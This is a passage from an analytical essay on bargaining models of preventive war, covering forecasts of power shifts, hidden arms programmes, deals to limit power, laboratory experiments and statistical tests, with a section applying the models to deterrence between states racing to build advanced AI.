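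In separate work on states seeking nuclear weapons, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or when the other side thinks the programme is near success, and unlikely in between. The other side threatens immediate conflict to get a late deal and only sanctions to get an early one, but it still has to offer the state more in the late deal. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme. In such cases, an early warning makes the negotiations longer without bringing an earlier agreement.

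### Private and shared forecasts

So far, only the declining actor has had the forecast. If the rising actor sees it too, nothing changes in the illustration unless the rising actor has a useful response. It still can't prevent a strike by offering concessions. A slow riser can't credibly claim to be slow, because a fast riser would make the same claim.

The result changes if a rising actor knows its own growth rate and can prove it without giving anything up, for example by opening its records. In case A with a forecast accuracy of 0.8, the declining actor strikes 38 percent of the time if rising actors can't prove their growth rates. If they can and the forecast is private, slow risers don't know whether it has mislabelled them as fast, so they all open their records in advance to be safe. The declining actor can then infer that any rival that keeps its records closed is a fast riser. It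 attacks all the fast risers, so it strikes 30 percent of the time.

If both sides see the forecast, a slow riser needs to open its records only when the forecast label is "large". When the label is "small", both slow and fast risers can keep their records closed, and the declining actor doesn't attack them. It attacks only fast risers correctly labelled "large", which happens 24 percent of the time. Sharing the forecast helps here because slow risers can show that they are slow without exposing every fast riser.

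This depends on the rising actor knowing more about its future than the forecast includes. Otherwise, it has no new information to prove. If the forecast is shared, a fast riser can also see that an attack may be coming, which could lead it to strike first.

Even when both sides have the same information, uncertainty may make peace harder to maintain if they have to fix the terms in advance. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that proposes a division of a country's resources to a rebel group. The rebels' strength then changes by a random amount that both sides see, and either side can accept the proposed split or go to war, but they can't renegotiate. If the rebels become much stronger, they will reject the split, and if they become much weaker, the government will try to seize everything.

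Under Taylor's assumptions, if war destroys a fifth of the resources, a split can guarantee peace only if the range of the rebels' possible chances of winning is no wider than 0.25. An equal split, for example, keeps the peace as long as their chance ends up between 0.375 and 0.625. When uncertainty is low, the government chooses a split that keeps the peace whatever the rebels' chance turns out to be, and it offers them more as uncertainty grows. Above a critical level of uncertainty, it stops guaranteeing peace and offers them less as uncertainty grows, so war becomes more likely.

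Bas and Schub find the opposite for states. In Taylor's model, a new balance of power makes an old agreement unacceptable, and the two sides could often avoid war if they could talk again. In a model of preventive war, the two sides can renegotiate in every period, and the declining actor attacks because it knows how those later negotiations will go. Better forecasts help rivals who have to make one agreement and cannot renegotiate it. Taylor adds that reducing uncertainty further has no value once the government prefers a safe split.

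### Uncertainty about why a rival is stalling

A declining actor may also be unsure whether its rival's behaviour is a sign of a coming power shift. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong, 2023) examines this problem for states whose talks have stalled. One state's power is either static or rising, and a delay will let a rising state complete its rise. A static state wants a settlement now and never stalls on purpose, but accidents such as illness, slow communications or domestic unrest may still delay the talks. The other state has to decide whether to wait or attack.

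Dong compares cases where this other state can see the cause of a delay with cases where it can't. In his numerical example, accidents stall the talks 45 percent of the time. Suppose also that the rise would increase the rising state's payoff from war from 0.35 of the prize to 0.75. If the other state can see the cause of a delay, his formulas imply that it attacks after any delay once it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be rising. Below that probability, it waits out accidents but attacks 55 percent of the time after deliberate stalling. A rising state therefore doesn't stall, and it can complete its rise only if an accident delays the talks.

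If the causes of delays are hidden, the cutoff falls to about 0.31. Below it, the other state tolerates every delay, so a rising state can stall each time and complete its rise in peace. With visible causes there would be no war in this range either, but fewer rising states would complete their rise. Between 0.31 and 0.5, hidden causes make war more likely. The other state knows that a rising rival would exploit its ignorance by stalling, so it attacks after any delay. Accidents alone stall the talks 45 percent of the time, so it attacks at least that often. With visible causes it would not attack.

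Hidden causes also give less protection as delays repeat. In a longer version of the model, a rising state has only some chance of completing its rise in each period. The other state grows more suspicious with each delay, as long as accidents are less common than periods in which a rising state makes no visible gain. Suppose accidents still happen 45 percent of the time and the chance of completing the rise is 10 percent per period. Each delay then doubles the odds the other state assigns to its rival rising. A suspicion of 10 percent becomes 18 percent after one delay, 31 after two, 47 after three and 64 after four. If the other state attacks once its suspicion passes 50 percent, it attacks after the fourth delay. By then, a rising state has had only about a one in three chance of completing its rise.

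Dong applies the model to two negotiations involving Japan. In January 1915, Japan presented China with twenty-one demands that would have given it control over much of the Chinese government. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, claimed poor health to limit the number of meetings and had his staff spend about an hour of each three-hour session serving tea and cigarettes. Chinese diplomats leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. Japan thought that the Western powers were too busy with the First World War to intervene and didn't suspect that China was stalling. By May, Britain and the United States had objected, and Japan dropped the most offensive demands.

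In the talks before the Russo-Japanese War, Russia took 52 days to make its first counter-proposal and about six weeks to make its second. Russian officials said that the emperor was on holiday, that the empress was ill and that they had to consult the viceroy at Port Arthur. Japan's leaders were unsure at first whether to believe this, but after more than four months they concluded that Russia was delaying to build up its forces, and they went to war. Itō Hirobumi, a senior Japanese statesman, wrote in February 1904 that this had been Russia's aim from the start.

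Both cases fit the model, but they differ in more than the length of the delay. Japan began with little suspicion of China and a good deal of suspicion of Russia, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from uncertainty about motives. Dong thinks Japan would probably have used force in 1915 if its leaders had understood what China was doing. Some Japanese officers did call for force, although impatience with the delay may be enough to explain why.

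### Uncertainty about what the rising side wants

Edelstein's 2017 book on great powers, *Over the Horizon*, considers uncertainty about a rising state's long-term aims. He argues that leaders tend to put off dealing with distant threats, hope to profit from cooperation in the meantime and are reluctant to act hastily when the future is unclear. Cooperation between declining and rising powers is therefore more common than the theory of preventive war suggests, though declining states may later regret giving a rival time to become dangerous. His cases are Germany in the late nineteenth century, the United States around 1900, Germany between the world wars and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War.

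Edelstein calls the choice a "now-or-later" dilemma in a 2017 piece for Page 99 Test, a blog where writers discuss a page of their own books. In the 1920s, Britain could try to constrain Germany at once or put off the burden of doing so. It was too concerned with its short-term economic problems to deal with a possible long-term threat, and the two countries cooperated to an unexpected degree. The rising power faces the same dilemma in reverse. According to *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a summary of his book by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, the two sides often have opposite time horizons. A patient rising power hides its capabilities and waits while the established power takes the short-term gains.

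Short horizons favour peace in the bargaining model too, but uncertainty about a rival's aims can separately restrain the declining actor. Suppose this actor knows that the power shift will be 0.4 but thinks that its rival might leave the existing terms alone. It then multiplies 0.4 by the chance that the rival will press its advantage, and attacks only if the result exceeds the threshold of 0.25, which requires a chance above 62.5 percent. An accurate forecast of power would leave this restraint in place, while an accurate forecast of the rival's aims could either remove it or make the declining actor feel safe.

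*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this reasoning to states racing to build advanced AI. It suggests that the United States could reduce the risk of preventive war by showing that it would not threaten its adversaries' existence even if its AI systems made that easy. Making adversaries somewhat more confident of this might be enough to keep them from attacking. But a state that planned to exploit its advantage would also want to appear restrained.

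*Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state and a rising state whose goals may or may not be compatible. In this model, if the declining state adopts limited containment short of war, a hostile rising state has less to gain by pretending to be cooperative. Cooperation is then better evidence that a rising state's aims are benign.

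## When the rival's rise is a choice that can be watched, traded or slowed

In the models discussed so far, the power shift happens whatever the two rivals do. But a state chooses whether to build a bomb or a fleet, and it may choose not to if it expects that building one would provoke an attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts between states come from military investments of this kind. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, writes that economic growth rarely produces such shifts.

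### Hidden investments and mistaken strikes

Debs and Monteiro model two states. One decides whether to invest in arms that would make it much stronger later. The other gets imperfect information about that decision, then chooses whether to attack before the investment takes effect. If investments are fully visible, a state that expects investing to provoke an attack doesn't invest, so peace holds. If the state might escape detection, it is tempted to arm in secret and reveal the arms only once they are in place. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

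An extension of the base example illustrates this, with numbers that are not Debs and Monteiro's. Both sides are very patient, and war destroys 0.2 of the pie. The rising actor's chance of winning is 0.3, or 0.6 if it invests, and investing uses up 0.06 of the pie per period. If it doesn't invest, it gets 0.24 per period in war or peace, because the declining actor offers no more than it must. If it invests and escapes attack, it gets 0.48 before subtracting the investment. The declining actor gains 0.04 by striking a rival that invested and loses 0.20 by striking one that didn't.

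Suppose the declining actor never raises a false alarm but may miss an investment. If it detects more than 75 percent of investments, the rising actor's chance of going undetected is too small to make investing worthwhile, so it doesn't invest and there is no war.

Below 75 percent, both sides have to be unpredictable. If the rising actor never invested, the declining actor would never strike, so the rising actor would gain by investing. But if it always invested, the declining actor would always strike and the investment would be wasted. In equilibrium, the declining actor strikes whenever it detects an investment. When it detects nothing, it strikes just often enough that its rival gains nothing on average by investing. The rising actor invests just often enough that a declining actor that has detected nothing is indifferent between striking and waiting.

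| Chance of detecting an investment | War destroys 0.2: frequency of war | War destroys 0.2: share of wars against non-investors | War destroys 0.1: frequency of war | War destroys 0.1: share of wars against non-investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 17% | 0.78 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 6% | 0.68 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 1% | 0.60 | 15% |
| 0.8 or more | 0 | – | 0 | – |

When war destroys 0.2, better detection hardly changes how often war occurs until detection is good enough to end war altogether. Below that level, better detection makes a declining actor more reassured when it sees no investment, so its rival can invest more often. The rival invests 83 percent of the time with no detection and 94 percent of the time when the chance of detection is 0.7.

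The table also shows why more effective strikes hit more innocent targets, as Debs and Monteiro find. A declining actor without evidence will strike only if it thinks a hidden investment is likely enough to justify the losses from war. That probability must be at least 83 percent when war destroys 0.2 of the pie, but only 37 percent when war destroys 0.1, so the actor will strike on much weaker suspicions.

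Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States attacked without conclusive evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Iraq turned out not to be. They argue that imperfect information is central to such wars, because the threat of attack would have deterred an investment that the United States could see. This is the opposite of the result for power shifts that no one chooses, where two perfectly informed rivals could still fight.

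### Stopping just short of the strike threshold

The rising actor may be able to choose how far to rise as well as whether to. In the base example, patient actors fight over a shift above 0.25. If the declining actor can observe the rise accurately, the rising actor could therefore limit the shift to about 0.24 and avoid an attack. A shift of almost 0.25 would increase the rising actor's share from 0.24 to nearly 0.44 and leave the declining actor with about 0.56, which is what it could expect from war. Observation prevents the war, but the rising actor takes nearly everything that the two sides save by not fighting.

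Alliances can face a similar limit. In the three-player model in *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021), allies restrict how much power their cooperation creates, or how quickly, to avoid provoking a shared enemy. Preventive war can still occur, but it is rare because the conditions that make it most attractive also make it unlikely.

The rising actor can stop just short of the threshold only if both sides agree on where it is. If the rising actor thinks war would destroy a quarter of the pie, it will put the threshold at 0.33 and may plan a shift of 0.3. A declining actor that expects war to destroy only a fifth sets a lower threshold and will attack. If the effects of an investment are hard to predict, the rising actor also needs a margin for error. More accurate forecasts would let it get closer to the threshold.

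Growth in small steps is harder to limit. Suppose the rising actor can now choose whether to take each 0.05 step in the slow rise from 0.3 to 0.8. No single step is worth a war, so the declining actor will fight only if it expects the remaining steps to add up to more than 0.25. That is true when the rising actor's chance is 0.5, but not once it reaches 0.55. If both sides work this out, the rising actor stops at 0.5, because the declining actor would attack to prevent the next step. If the declining actor doubted that the rising actor would stop there, it would attack at the start. If it judged each step separately, it would let the rising actor reach 0.8.

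The threat of attack also fails if the rising actor cannot stop growing. A more accurate forecast can then provoke a war that it would deter if the growth were a choice.

If the declining actor learns of an investment only after it has paid off, it can no longer prevent the shift. If it finds out while the investment is under way and its rival can't reverse course, it attacks. The threat of attack deters the rival only if the rival expects detection when it decides whether to invest. If the declining actor attacks because it predicts that its rival will invest, rather than because it has seen the investment, the rival has a reason to hold back only if doing so would have changed the prediction.

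### Watching a programme that takes years

In Debs and Monteiro's model, one state either invests or doesn't, but a weapons programme can take years, and a rival has to judge how far it has progressed. In Bas and Coe's model of nuclear proliferation, the programme has to complete two stages. While the state keeps investing, it completes the first stage with probability *ε* in each period and then the second with probability *λ*. The rival learns the programme's current stage with probability *σ* in each period and otherwise learns nothing. If the programme succeeds, both states know immediately.

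The observer's suspicion can grow even without news. Suppose the programme's chance of reaching the second stage in each period (*ε*) is 0.2, and its chance of producing a weapon in each period once there (*λ*) is 0.1. Under Bas and Coe's formula, the chance that the programme has reached the second stage rises from 18 percent after one period without news to 52 percent after four. But if *ε* is 0.1 and *λ* is 0.4, this chance never exceeds 17 percent, because a programme that had reached the second stage would probably have produced a weapon already.

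When war is possible and the states have no deal, the observer attacks if it learns that the programme has reached the second stage, or if it goes long enough without news. It tolerates investment and early progress because an immediate attack would give up the benefits of peace to prevent a danger that might still be distant. The rival therefore invests at every opportunity, so observation deters less here than in Debs and Monteiro's model.

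A much larger power shift or a much less damaging war makes the observer attack sooner, which leads to more wars and more mistaken ones. Making the second stage easier usually has a similar effect. The observer often attacks so much earlier that a faster programme is less likely to succeed.

Better monitoring generally makes the observer more patient and reduces the number of mistaken wars. Its effect on the total number of wars is less predictable. The observer detects and attacks advanced programmes more often, but it also learns more often that a programme is still at the first stage, and then gives that programme more time. If monitoring was poor and the observer impatient, the extra time can outweigh the extra attacks, so better monitoring can lead to fewer wars and more successful programmes. Bas and Coe point out that policies intended to reduce proliferation may then encourage it.

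Estimates of Iran's nuclear programme show how new information can lengthen the time states think they have before a rival succeeds. Bas and Coe cite sources suggesting that, from 2003 to early 2005, the United States and Israel thought Iran was within four years of success. New developments in 2005 apparently led the United States to push its estimate back to 2010 at the earliest.

*Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a Chicago Policy Review summary of this research, gives some of the evidence for the model. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases where intelligence estimates put success less than four years away and in 1.9 percent of other cases. States were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they thought success was near.

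The pattern has important exceptions. Some states evidently strike well before the last good moment. Bas and Coe classify three of the programmes that were attacked as first-stage programmes that no potential attacker thought were near success: the Iraqi programme that Israel struck in 1981, the Iranian programme whose reactor Iraq attacked in the 1980s, and the Syrian programme that Israel struck in 2007. Attacks are infrequent even in near-success cases, which suggests that other considerations usually outweigh the fear of a power shift.

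Bas and Coe study deals to stop nuclear programmes and find that an agreement is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without one. An observer that would tolerate its rival's programme anyway has little leverage to persuade the rival to give it up.

### Bargaining over power itself

If both sides can foresee a dangerous power shift, they might agree to make it smaller. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states don't give up some of the capabilities that frighten their rivals. In his basic model, two fully informed states negotiate over territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. They never fight, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

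In the base example, the rising actor's chance of winning is about to increase from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose it gives up enough resources to stop at 0.5. The remaining shift of 0.2 is below the strike threshold, so the declining actor does not attack. The rising actor gets 0.40 instead of the 0.24 it could expect if the declining actor attacked. Giving up the resources works where a promise would not, because it prevents the rising actor from becoming strong enough to demand more.

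States have made bargains like this. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers limited their fleets, and Chadefaux reports that the treaty involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. He also points out that some restraint involves no treaty, because a state that expects trouble may never start building.

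A bargain may compensate one side with something taken from a third party. Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, which received Polish territory in the partition of 1772 as compensation for Russia's gains.

Chadefaux identifies several ways in which such bargains can fail:

- **Some capabilities are hard to transfer or divide.** A state can't hand over its experience or morale, and acquiring a first nuclear weapon may change the balance of power all at once. Chadefaux thinks the first difficulty is less serious than it seems, because a state can usually offset these strengths by giving up material resources.
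- **The same assets may provide both benefits and power.** Territory is valuable in peace and also helps a state win wars. A patient rising state may give up some territory now because it expects its growth to repay it later. If it cares less about the future than the declining state does, it may refuse.
- **The rising state may have other rivals.** Disarming to satisfy one leaves it weaker against the rest, and the cost of a concession rises with the number of rivals.
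- **Domestic politics may get in the way.** In 1930, an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi, whose signature on a naval agreement many right-wing politicians and the army regarded as treason. A later leader may also abandon the agreement.

Chadefaux's basic model is also limited because it ends after two periods, so the rising state never has time to rebuild what it gave up. In a longer relationship, the concession protects the declining state only while rebuilding is slow or easy to detect. His example of the European Coal and Steel Community, founded by a 1951 treaty, partly addresses this. Its High Authority could monitor French and German production and fine violators, though it could not physically enforce the agreement. Monitoring would still give early warning, and any sustained violation would look deliberate.

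### Slowing the rise or making war less rewarding

A declining actor could try to slow its rival's growth without starting a full-scale war. *Hassling* (Schram 2021) studies low-level military operations with this aim. Suppose such operations reduced the coming shift in the base example from 0.3 to 0.2. The declining actor would prefer them to war as long as they cost it less than 0.04 of the pie per period, which is the difference between its payoffs from peace and war when the shift is 0.2. The operations fail to prevent war if they cost more than this, or if the remaining shift is above the threshold and the loss from it still exceeds the cost of attacking.

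Hidden capabilities can also make this approach backfire. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram considers a rising state that doesn't know how well its rival can disrupt its growth, so it can't tell how fast it can grow without provoking disruption or war. Improving the rival's ability to disrupt can then make the outcome worse. Accurate knowledge of what the rival can do would remove this particular uncertainty.

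The rising actor can also make an attack less rewarding without slowing its own growth. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen 2021) models a rising state that can remove a barrier to trade with a declining one. Removing the barrier would make the market more valuable, and therefore more attractive to fight over, so the rising state keeps it until the power shift is complete. A war before then would leave the barrier in place permanently, and the winner would get a less valuable market.

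In the base example, then, the declining actor can expect 0.52 of each full pie if it waits for the shift and the removal of the barrier, or 0.56 of each reduced pie if it attacks first. A barrier that permanently reduced the prize by a little over 7 percent would be enough to make it wait.

Liu and Wen give three conditions for this result. The power shift must be large enough to provoke war, since otherwise the rising state would remove the barrier at once. The barrier must reduce the future value of trade enough to deter an attack. And the rising state must prefer peace with the barrier to a war over the full market. The mechanism also depends on war making the barrier harder to remove, because the barrier would provide little protection if the winner could remove it after the war.

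Their main example is trade between the United States and China. They argue that trade barriers restrained conflict before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that removing them helped cause the trade war of 2018. The timing fits the model, but one case isn't enough to separate this effect from the other changes in those years. *Hassling as Money Burning* applies the same reasoning to low-level conflict, which can discourage a preventive war, even without slowing the rising side, by reducing what the victor would gain.

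A declining actor that is unsure of its rival's goals can also use limited containment, which makes the rival's cooperation a more reliable sign of benign aims. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, this sign is reliable enough to avert preventive war even when the coming shift is large, though containment causes some competition between states whose goals are compatible. If the declining state already knows that its rival's goals conflict with its own, containment offers no such reassurance, and preventive war can still be rational.

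### Threatened sabotage in a race between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the same logic to states competing to develop advanced AI. It proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The concern is superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

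*Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the proposal, says rivals would intervene because a state that built superintelligence could undermine their security if it controlled the system, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals might therefore threaten cyberattacks on the project, and the threat alone could deter it. In the bargaining model, this is a threat of preventive attack against a power shift that the rising state chooses.

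The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after an attack. That retaliation is possible if enough weapons survive. Sabotage, however, has to happen before the AI project succeeds, so the threat of it depends on timely information about the project's progress.

Longterm Wiki's online reference page *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists criticisms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. These organisations have questioned whether states could observe the relevant projects, what would trigger sabotage, whether sabotage would escalate and whether the nuclear comparison holds.

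The first three criticisms correspond to conditions in the models above. When states can't observe each other well, they are more likely to invest in secret and to attack states that have not made a bid for dominance. If the trigger is unclear, a rising state can't know where to stop. Escalation makes sabotage more dangerous for the state that carries it out and may make the threat less believable, since the possible responses range from espionage to physical strikes on data centres.

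Hendrycks and colleagues treat the relative ease of sabotage as a reason to expect deterrence. Debs and Monteiro's result suggests that easy sabotage helps only if states can observe each other's projects well. When sabotage is easy and observation is poor, a state has less reason to wait for evidence before acting. The strike threshold also falls when an attack destroys little of the stake. If it destroys only 5 percent, even a shift of about 0.05 can provoke patient rivals, which leaves little room for any state to move ahead. Sabotage that only delays a project for a few months is closer to Schram's low-level conflict, since the saboteur may have to repeat it.

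In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They also say that stabilising measures are needed. Even if states would threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommended, whether these threats kept the peace would still depend on good observation and a clear trigger.

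### Which parts of AI growth are choices

These models assume that somebody decides whether the rising side will grow. For AI systems, the clearest examples are training runs and compute purchases. A large training run uses many processors and a great deal of electricity over weeks or months, and whoever controls it can stop it. New data centres take time to build, and their construction and electricity use are visible. A rival could threaten to attack if this growth crossed a threshold, or the two sides could agree on a limit.

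Better algorithms are harder to control. Somebody may choose to look for them, but once found, they can spread through publication, theft or staff who change jobs, and nobody can give the knowledge back. They can also make existing processors more useful without a purchase that a rival could observe. Chadefaux's argument about knowledge and morale offers a partial solution, because an AI system that gained a better algorithm could give up some compute to compensate. The two sides would still have to agree on how much compute the algorithm was worth. If both received the same algorithm, the balance might still shift towards whichever had more compute to run it on.

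Self-improvement may begin as a choice and become difficult to stop. A system that is already improving itself could satisfy its rival only if it or its operator could pause the process and show that it had paused. If improvement came in many small steps, perhaps no single step would be worth fighting over. If it came very quickly, the rival might not have time to observe it and respond before the shift was complete.

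Who makes the choice also matters. An AI system's operator may decide how much compute to buy and when to train a successor, and the system itself may be unable to refuse. A rival's threats against the system would then deter nothing unless they also influenced the operator. If the rival could neither influence the operator nor trade with it, the growth would be outside both systems' control, even though the operator had chosen it.

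## Evidence from wars between states and from laboratory games

The bargaining models imply that rivals who keep no secrets from each other can still fight over a coming power shift, and that an enforceable promise would prevent the fight. This is hard to test with historical wars, because states always keep some secrets and rarely have anyone to enforce their agreements. In a laboratory, an experimenter can vary secrecy and enforcement separately. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) did this with 70 Harvard students.

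### Secrecy and enforcement

In Quek's game, two players bargain over a prize of 10 points. In the first stage, the rising player demands a share, and the declining player either accepts or fights. A war at this stage gives each player 5 points, minus 2 for fighting. If the declining player accepts, the game moves to a second stage, in which a war would give the rising player 7 points and the declining player 3, again minus 2 each. The players receive their shares of the prize only at the end.

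In half of the first ten rounds, the rising player could ask for more in the second stage. In the other half, the computer carried over the player's first demand. About half of the players knew that a war would take 2 points from each side. The rest knew only their own loss and were led to believe that their opponent's could be anything from 0 to 4.

Without enforcement, the rising player can demand 9 points in the second stage, because the declining player would get only 1 from a war then. The declining player would get 3 points by fighting in the first stage, so it does better to fight early. The rising player has nothing to hand over before the shift, so in theory even a tiny shift would lead to war. The game tests whether a commitment problem causes fighting, but not how large a shift has to be to cause it.

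Of the games without enforcement, 59 percent ended in war, compared with 20 percent of those with it. The frequencies of war in the four conditions were:

| | Both players' war costs known | Only own war cost known |
|---|---|---|
| First demand enforced | 17% | 23% |
| First demand not enforced | 63% | 55% |

Secrecy about costs made almost no difference overall. War occurred in 40 percent of games when costs were public and in 39 percent when they were private. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015), the published version of the study, draws the same conclusion.

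The players' choices suggest that they fought for the reason the theory gives. When the declining player accepted a first demand that nobody enforced, the rising player later broke the agreement 93 percent of the time. Declining players seem to have expected this, since 89 percent of the wars without enforcement began in the first stage. Quek also switched the conditions after the fifth round. From that round to the next, the frequency of war rose from 22 to 67 percent among players who lost enforcement and fell from 63 to 25 percent among those who gained it.

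The result for private information is less conclusive. With enforcement, war was six percentage points more common when costs were private, as theory predicts. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 173 games in that comparison, Quek could easily have missed a modest effect. The private information was also limited to war costs, which could not be ruinous, and every player knew the balance of power in both stages. The experiment suggests that learning a rival's war costs does little to prevent a fight over a power shift that both sides already foresee. It did not test what players would do if they were unsure about the shift itself.

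### The size of the shift and the cost of fighting

Abbink, Dong and Huang tested the strike threshold more directly in *Preventive Wars* (2022), with 470 students in Nanjing. Their game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. In each stage, the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A war in either stage cancels all the offers, the winner takes all 20 tokens, and each side pays a fixed cost.

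In the baseline version, the declining player would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second, and fighting costs each side 5 tokens. An early war is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The most it can count on from peace is 10. Once it has accepted 10 tokens, it would do worse by risking them in a later war worth only 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1, so the rising player has no need to offer it anything in the second stage. In theory, the declining player therefore always fights in the first stage.

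In a second version, the declining player's initial chance of winning is 0.7. An early war is now worth 9 tokens, so an offer of 9 or 10 in the first stage should prevent war. Other versions let the rising player bind itself to its second offer, let the players exchange messages for two minutes before each round, keep the same pairs together for all 20 rounds, or change the cost of fighting.

| Version | Theory predicts | Early wars | Early wars after a first offer of 10 |
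|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller power shift | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Rising player can bind itself | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Messages before play | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same pairs throughout | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

The number of early wars always differed from the baseline in the direction that theory or common sense would suggest, but by much less than the theory's all-or-nothing predictions. Many declining players kept the peace when they should have fought, perhaps because they preferred a sure 10 tokens to a gamble that paid 15 or lost 5. Others fought over offers they should have accepted. When war was very costly, for example, a first offer of 8 was worth more than fighting, but declining players often held out for 10. Punishing stingy offers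 in this way seems to have worked, since rising players soon offered 10 almost every time and early wars nearly disappeared.

The ability to make a binding promise helped less here than in Quek's experiment. One likely reason is that an equal split beats war in Quek's game but not in this one. In Quek's game, half the prize is 5 points, and the player offered it could get 3 from war. In Abbink and colleagues' game, half the total is 10 tokens, and the declining player can expect 11 from war. The rising player therefore has to promise more than half to keep the peace, even though its promise is binding. In 42 percent of cases, it promised less than 11, and the declining player then fought about 60 percent of the time. When it promised 11 or more, the declining player fought 32 percent of the time.

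Abbink and colleagues found that, among the versions that left the payoffs unchanged, the one with messages reduced war the most, even though players could not enforce anything they wrote. Many pairs used the messages to settle on an equal split, either 10 tokens and then none, or 5 in each stage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 about 66 percent of the time in the baseline and 31 percent of the time with messages. The messages do not seem to have made promises more credible. Rising players also announced a plan for their second offer, and declining players ignored it in every version where it was not binding.

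### A longer future

In many games, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. The bargaining model predicts that this expectation reduces cooperation when power is about to shift, because a longer future gives the declining actor more to lose. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested this prediction with 72 students.

Tingley used Fearon's version of the model, in which war costs each side a fixed amount *c* instead of a fraction of every future pie. The declining player should fight if

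*δ*(*p* + *D*) − *p* > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

The rising player's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 afterwards, and *c* was 0.2 of one period's pie. The chance that the game continues for another period, *δ*, was 0.7 for half of the students. This makes the left side 0.19 and the right side 0.018, so the model predicts war. For the other half, *δ* was 0.3, which makes the left side negative, so the model predicts peace.

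The students played each opponent twice. The first time, students with the longer expected future and those with the shorter one rejected the first offer, and so went to war, at almost the same rate. The second time, students with the longer future rejected 63 percent of first offers and the others rejected 51 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was much clearer for first offers worth at least 70 percent of the pie. Students with the longer future rejected 61 percent of these and the others rejected 35 percent.

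The cost of war, rather than the weight of the future, may explain part of this difference. A game lasts 3.3 periods on average when *δ* is 0.7 and 1.4 periods when *δ* is 0.3. Because the cost was fixed, a war used up about 12 percent of the expected total in the longer game and 28 percent in the shorter one. Abbink and colleagues' results suggest that a difference in relative cost like this would matter by itself.

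In all three experiments, players behaved more as the theory predicts as they gained experience. In the last three rounds of Quek's experiment (8 to 10), with unswitched and switched rounds combined, war occurred in 65 percent of games without enforcement and 6 percent with it. In Abbink and colleagues' baseline, declining players became more likely to fight as the rounds went on, controlling for the size of the offer. Tingley also ran the longer game with students from a game theory course. Those who had heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, although the margin of error included zero.

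### What the experiments leave out

The players were students who earned between about $10 and $24 for roughly an hour. Quek argues that such small stakes probably make the effect of a commitment problem look weaker than it is, because people would be less trusting if a broken agreement could lead to deaths. But a real war also destroys far more than a few points, which could make people less willing to start one. Abbink and colleagues found that high fighting costs could nearly eliminate early wars.

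In all three experiments, the players also knew exactly how large the power shift would be and when it would happen. The experiments show how people act on a perfect forecast, but none compares a perfect forecast with a poor one. An experimenter could make that comparison by warning the declining player of a coming shift and varying how often the warning was right.

### Statistical tests on states

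Researchers who study real wars can observe how power changed, but the theory of preventive war is about how leaders expected it to change. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to approximate those expectations with a statistical model that predicts states' future power. They used the predictions to estimate each state's chance of winning a future war against a particular rival. As that chance increased, the rival became more likely to start a war against the state, as the theory predicts.

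This evidence supports the basic mechanism, but a researcher's forecast is a weak proxy for a leader's. Leaders rely on intelligence reports, advisers and guesses about a rival's plans, and they can be confident and wrong. If American leaders in the late 1940s expected the Soviet Union to take much longer than it did to build a bomb, as Bas and Coe argue, a model that correctly predicted the Soviet test would misrepresent what they believed. Leaders may also worry about a specific problem, such as a shortage of one fuel, that has little effect on a general measure of power.

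Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose states attack 20 percent of the time when their leaders expect a large shift and 2 percent of the time otherwise. If the two situations are equally common and the researcher's forecast matches the leaders' expectation three times out of four, the researcher will find attacks in 15.5 percent of cases with a predicted large shift and 6.5 percent of the others. The measured gap is 9 percentage points, half the true gap of 18.

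Other problems could exaggerate the effect. A state that expects a war for some other reason may arm for it, and the model would then predict both growing power and conflict. The record is also incomplete. As Quek points out, leaders who restrain themselves before a crisis may prevent it, so it never enters the data. This gap matters especially for chosen power shifts, which the threat of attack can deter.

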